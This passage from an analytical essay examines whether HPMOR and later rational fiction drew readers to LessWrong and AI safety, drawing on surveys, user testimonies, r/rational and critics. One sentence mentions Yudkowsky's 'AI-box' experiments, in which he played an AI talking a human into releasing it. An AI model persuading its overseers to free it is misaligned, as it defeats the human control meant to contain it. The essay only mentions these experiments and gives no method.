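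A referral to LessWrong also can't be counted as a conversion to AI safety. In 2014, respondents chose the disaster they thought most likely to wipe out over 90% of humanity before 2100. Unfriendly AI got 244 votes (16.2%), fewer than a bioengineered pandemic, which got 310. Someone who ranked AI second could still take it very seriously.

### Who is missing from the figures

These surveys are voluntary, and many active users don't take them. In 2012, some of Alexander's friends close to the community hadn't heard of the survey until he mentioned it. Another user had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments each, but only about 600 respondents had ever commented. By that comparison, about 800 regular commenters had either left the site or not taken the survey.

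The number of respondents has also varied widely, from 3,083 in 2016 to 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023, partly because of publicity. About a quarter of the 2023 respondents found the survey somewhere other than LessWrong, mostly on the chat service Discord. The organiser promoted it less the following year, when the total halved. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error on HPMOR's share would have been about seven percentage points in 2022 and five in 2024. The apparent peak in 2022 and the drop in 2024 could therefore be largely noise.

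The surveys also leave out people who visited but didn't stay. HPMOR's share of newcomers was therefore higher than the table suggests if its readers were more likely than blog readers to leave, and lower if they were more likely to stay. Because respondents name only one source, someone who discovered HPMOR through *Luminosity* and then found LessWrong through HPMOR would normally be counted under HPMOR.

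The largest gap in the surveys is that they leave out readers who never came to LessWrong. More people paid for the Russian printing of HPMOR than have ever answered a LessWrong survey. Without a count of each story's readers, it is impossible to tell what fraction of them went on to the site. In the 2014 survey, 385 people had come through HPMOR and 17 through other fiction. A story with a hundredth of HPMOR's readers, each just as likely to go on to LessWrong, would have accounted for only about four people in that survey, so the smaller number doesn't show that other fiction was less likely to bring its readers to the site.

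## What readers, writers and critics report

Surveys count the people who arrived but reveal little about how they went from enjoying a story to joining a community. Some LessWrong users have described this in their own words. Most of their accounts involve HPMOR, and hardly any begin with a later story by another author.

### Other stories that led to LessWrong

In *How did you come to find LessWrong*, a thread that appears to date from late 2011, about fifteen users mention HPMOR. Only two say *Three Worlds Collide* led them to the site. One saw a reference to it in Agora Nomic, an online game whose players vote to change the rules, searched for the source, and some weeks later "emerged from my room having read most of the archives". The other credits "Eliezer Yudkowsky's Babyeaters fiction" but had already read occasional posts on Overcoming Bias. A third user read HPMOR, then *Three Worlds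 Collide*, then the archives.

These cases provide little evidence about the genre that followed HPMOR. Yudkowsky wrote *Three Worlds Collide* a year before HPMOR and published it among his essays, so anyone who found the story was already close to the essays. Nobody in the thread names *Luminosity*, which had been online for more than a year by then. *Friendship is Optimal* and *The Metropolitan Man* did not exist yet.

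Fiction from outside the genre did better. Four people mention *Dresden Codak*, a science fiction webcomic, or the forums of the site that hosted it. One of them noticed that the comic's artist had been to a Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and followed links to the speakers' websites, of which Yudkowsky's held their attention longest. Another user started from *Orion's Arm*, a collaboratively written science fiction setting, and worked through its links and recommended books until they reached Yudkowsky's institute and then his blog. In both cases, the people behind the fiction mentioned something real that a curious reader could look up, and neither route depended on a hero who reasons well. This supports the idea that HPMOR's pointer to LessWrong mattered, and not only its fame.

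Accounts like these show that the route exists, but not how common it is, because only people who arrived and stayed were there to answer. They also don't show whether these people would have come anyway, though several of the HPMOR accounts suggest that some would at least have had other chances. At least four of those who mention HPMOR had already come across LessWrong or Yudkowsky's essays, and the story led them to use a site they had previously only visited. One used to read a page, find it important, close the browser and "absolutely forget about it", but came back after HPMOR and read many of the essays. Another had stopped regularly reading Yudkowsky in about 2009 and recognised the ideas when someone linked to HPMOR's fifth chapter.

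HPMOR didn't always lead readers to LessWrong quickly. One person loved it, but found an essay by the same author dull and didn't use their LessWrong bookmark for months.

*Luminosity Twilight fanfic discussion thread* comes closest to showing a reader who reached LessWrong through *Luminosity*. One newcomer there had moved over from FanFiction.Net on the recommendation of "Less Wrong", Yudkowsky's pen name on that site, and so had probably been reading HPMOR. The newcomer asked how to enlarge the text on an iPod. Another commenter says he is a Polish fan of *Twilight* who doesn't generally like fan fiction. He seems to be the kind of outsider *Luminosity* might have recruited, and the novel did get him to post on LessWrong. But he came to talk about *Twilight*, and his comment doesn't show that he took up anything else on the site.

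### Readers who went on from HPMOR, and readers who stopped

It is much easier to find people who came to LessWrong through HPMOR and then read more rational fiction. In a first post on LessWrong, a user called Dave said that HPMOR had "turned on" his interest in rationality, which he had been studying for a couple of months. He had also read *Judge on a Boat*, a novel by another LessWrong user, and found it as satisfying as HPMOR.

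One reader of *Luminosity* had never read *Twilight* but thought the novel even better than HPMOR, and found Bella more believable than Yudkowsky's Harry. Another was listening to it at the gym in a synthetic voice and thought of trying some of Yudkowsky's essays the same way afterwards. So a later story could deepen the interest of people who had already found rational fiction.

One commenter thought *Luminosity* presented Alicorn's ideas more persuasively than HPMOR presented Yudkowsky's. Bella is a plausible seventeen-year-old and no prodigy, so readers can easily identify with her, and her habits of mind let her hold her own among powerful supernatural beings. The novel's keenest readers were already on LessWrong. If the commenter is right, that does more to explain the novel's absence from people's accounts of how they found the site than any lack of persuasiveness. One of these readers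 compared Bella's embarrassment at asking vampires not to eat people with that of urging friends to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Alicorn replied that the parallel hadn't occurred to her.

Other readers became only partly involved. *Why I Am Not a Rationalist* is a first-person account by someone who had read all of HPMOR and some of Yudkowsky's essays, attended a couple of meetups and signed up for cryonics, but declined to go further. One reason was that rational thinking can establish what is true but can't by itself settle what to do, which also takes value judgements. Several of the writer's friends stayed away entirely and warned that the community was a cult. A survey might well count the writer as someone who joined through HPMOR, even though the writer rejects the label "rationalist".

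Fans' enthusiasm could also put readers off. One LessWrong commenter followed HPMOR with a group of college friends, who speculated about the plot as each chapter came out. They later lost interest, partly because they learned that some people took the story seriously enough to change their lives over it.

A reader can enjoy a story that fans recommend as rational without noticing that it belongs to a genre. One effective altruist read *Worm*, a long superhero serial that often appears on lists of rational fiction, at least a year before hearing of the genre, and remembers it simply as fun. The story didn't lead this reader to r/rational, let alone to LessWrong.

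### Readers of LessWrong who became authors

*Judge on a Boat*, by contrast, came from someone who read the blogs first and then wrote fiction. Its author had read Overcoming Bias before LessWrong existed, and had followed Yudkowsky since hearing of his "AI-box" experiments, in which he played an AI trying to talk a human into releasing it. In November 2012, after years of reading without commenting, the author joined National Novel Writing Month, in which people try to draft a novel in thirty days. The author announced the result in their first comment on LessWrong.

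The novel is set in a future where schools teach techniques of rationality and every citizen must reach a minimum standard. Experts in ethics, called Judges, have great authority. Nicole Angel, a trainee from a settlement near Mars, is taking her final examinations when she is set adrift in a lifeboat with a small group and has to act as their Judge before she has qualified. In a second strand, a new Judge named Emmanuel Verrens studies a novel of her adventures, guided by a senior colleague, and finds that he thinks much as she does.

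This premise follows the 2009 standard closely, since Nicole's skill comes from training that her whole society shares. Emmanuel also resembles the reader that writers of such fiction hope for, someone who learns to reason by following a character's thoughts. The author had planned to write about moral philosophy rather than to teach rationality, but the book changed because the author was using LessWrong "as an ideas pump".

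Some better-known writers also came to the fiction from the community. Alicorn was a LessWrong user before *Luminosity*, and Iceman had the site's users edit *Friendship is Optimal*. A member of the effective altruism forum later wrote a fantasy novel in the style of Chinese tales about immortals, to explore how such a society would deal with a threat that nobody could defeat in combat. The hero is an effective altruist and a rationalist, and the author reports that the novel did much better than anything they had written before. There is therefore much stronger testimony that the community produced the fiction than that later fiction brought people into the community.

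### What r/rational's members talk about

In an undated snapshot, r/rational had 25,965 subscribers, about eight times the number of people who took the LessWrong survey with the most respondents. Many of those subscribers may no longer visit Reddit. The forum's description doesn't include an estimate of how many members belong to the rationalist community.

Its weekly routine centres on stories. On Mondays, members ask for and recommend things to read, "rational" or otherwise. Saturdays are for munchkinry, a term from role-playing games for exploiting rules in ways their designer didn't intend. Someone proposes a magical power with clear limits, and others work out how to get the most from it or beat an opponent who has it. The organisers rule out powers such as omniscience, which would leave no puzzle. Members practise a kind of reasoning this way, though skill at finding loopholes in invented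 rules may not carry over to ordinary life.

The forum used to have a separate weekly thread on general rationality, but has merged it into the Friday open thread for anything else. This is the clearest sign that the forum has moved away from its origins.

The other posts in the snapshot are similar, and none concerns LessWrong or the dangers of AI. Members ask when the fantasy serial *A Practical Guide to Sorcery* will end, and look for books with villainous protagonists or fiction about salvaging derelict spaceships. Someone reports that most of *Worth the Candle* is no longer free online because it is moving to Kindle. A developer advertises a browser extension that makes serials easier to read on Patreon, the site where many authors take payment. One user wants to hide the chapter updates, which far outnumber everything else.

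New writers can arrive with no connection to LessWrong or AI safety. One, who writes *The Last Particle*, a Royal Road serial about an apocalypse that changes the laws of nature, posted on the forum minutes after learning that the genre existed. The forum still has some links to its past, such as a sidebar recommendation for Yudkowsky's guide to writing rationalist fiction and the optional story labels "educational" and "transhumanism", but a member could spend years there without needing to follow any of them.

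### Condescension, emotion and power

Criticism of rational fiction's culture matters to recruitment because readers who dislike a genre's tone are unlikely to follow its links. The most common complaint Fanlore records is condescension. Critics accuse fans of pseudo-intellectualism and of calling characters or people who disagree with them stupid or irrational. The label can make this worse, because calling a story rational raises expectations that an amateur writer often can't meet.

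Some members deny the charge and others accept it. Fanlore's example of acceptance is a post by Yudkowsky about reducing negativity on r/rational, which makes a flat denial harder to believe.

*On rationalist fiction* makes the complaint more carefully. It argues that holding up a character's inner monologue as a model of rational thought is presumptuous, and suggests treating it as an exercise for writer and reader instead. It also points out that thinking clearly takes time, energy, food and freedom from stress, which many people lack. A story that ignores this may treat hardship as a failure of intellect.

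The same essay offers a good reply, which is that a writer who has to give every character understandable reasons can't make minor characters do foolish things just to move the plot along. The author argues that popular fiction does this first to characters who aren't white men. On this view, the genre's methods can make a writer more respectful of other people, whatever its fans are like.

Critics also say that rational fiction neglects emotion. Fanlore reports that the genre's supporters, including Yudkowsky, acknowledge this as a common failure and think writers should avoid it. *On rationalist fiction* explains that a character may act out of anger or infatuation, as long as the story has shown that tendency before the plot depends on it. So the genre's definition allows for emotion, but an author who cares mainly about puzzles can easily leave it out. Fanlore also lists a counterargument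 to the genre, *The Irrationalfic Manifesto*, by Ozymandias, a blogger from within the rationalist community.

The complaint about power fantasy is harder to answer. Some readers think people enjoy these stories for the hero's victories, and that the reasoning is there to justify them. An r/rational member says that heroes who exploit magic systems tend to be reckless killers with no personality beyond ambition, and can name only one serial, *Super Supportive*, that avoids this.

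A reader raised the same objection to *Luminosity* in 2010. The reader liked Bella's notebooks but lost patience when she planned to take over the world. "That isn't a rationality boost," the reader wrote, complaining that this was another story in which one genius takes on everybody. Alicorn answered that she had changed Bella's personality as well as her reasoning, which concedes that the ambition doesn't simply follow from thinking better. The plot is a stronger defence. Another commenter noted that a late chapter had shattered the impression that Bella could fix any flaw in her plans, so she does suffer for her overconfidence.

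Fanlore notes that the fantasy of competence may be why some people read the genre at all. If so, that fantasy widens the genre's audience but also makes it less effective at recruiting, because readers who come to see characters win have no particular reason to study the method.

### The fiction as a recruiting pipeline

Critics of the AI safety movement have recently begun to discuss what its members read. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, responds to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Duncan argues that the public can't judge such warnings without knowing the subculture behind them, whose alumni work at AI laboratories, safety institutes and foundations. He begins his account of the subculture's stranger features with "A Harry Potter fanfic used as a recruiting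 pipeline".

The description is fair for HPMOR, at least by 2015, when Yudkowsky was advertising for mathematicians in its notes. Duncan's opening scene supplies an example. The scene is a winter ceremony in Berkeley where nearly five hundred people contemplated the possible end of humanity. The ceremony's founder, Raymond Arnold, now helps to run LessWrong, where he posts as Raemon. In *How did you come to find LessWrong*, someone wrote that a friend had pointed them to HPMOR, and Raemon replied, "Likewise." A single reader can matter far more to a movement than a survey would show, since it counts each reader once. But the charge concerns one fan fiction and doesn't extend to the stories that came after it. The way people came to fear AI also doesn't settle whether they are right to fear it.

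Noosphere89 makes the wider claim that "a major influx" of people worried about AI doom came from HPMOR and the *My Little Pony* fan fiction *Friendship is Optimal*. Noosphere89 credits the idea to two other users in a Discord chat, so it is second-hand testimony about other people's histories. The surveys suggest that few people came to LessWrong through stories other than HPMOR, but this doesn't refute the claim, because readers of *Friendship is Optimal* could start worrying about AI without joining the site.

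Readers' responses to *Friendship is Optimal* give some reason to doubt that it drew them to AI safety. According to TV Tropes, some had to be told that the story was cosmic horror, not wish fulfilment, and a reader who wants to live with its AI, Celest-A.I., has missed the warning. Others understood it, but the person who started the forum thread *Friendship is Optimal* applied it to the AIs of another science fiction universe.
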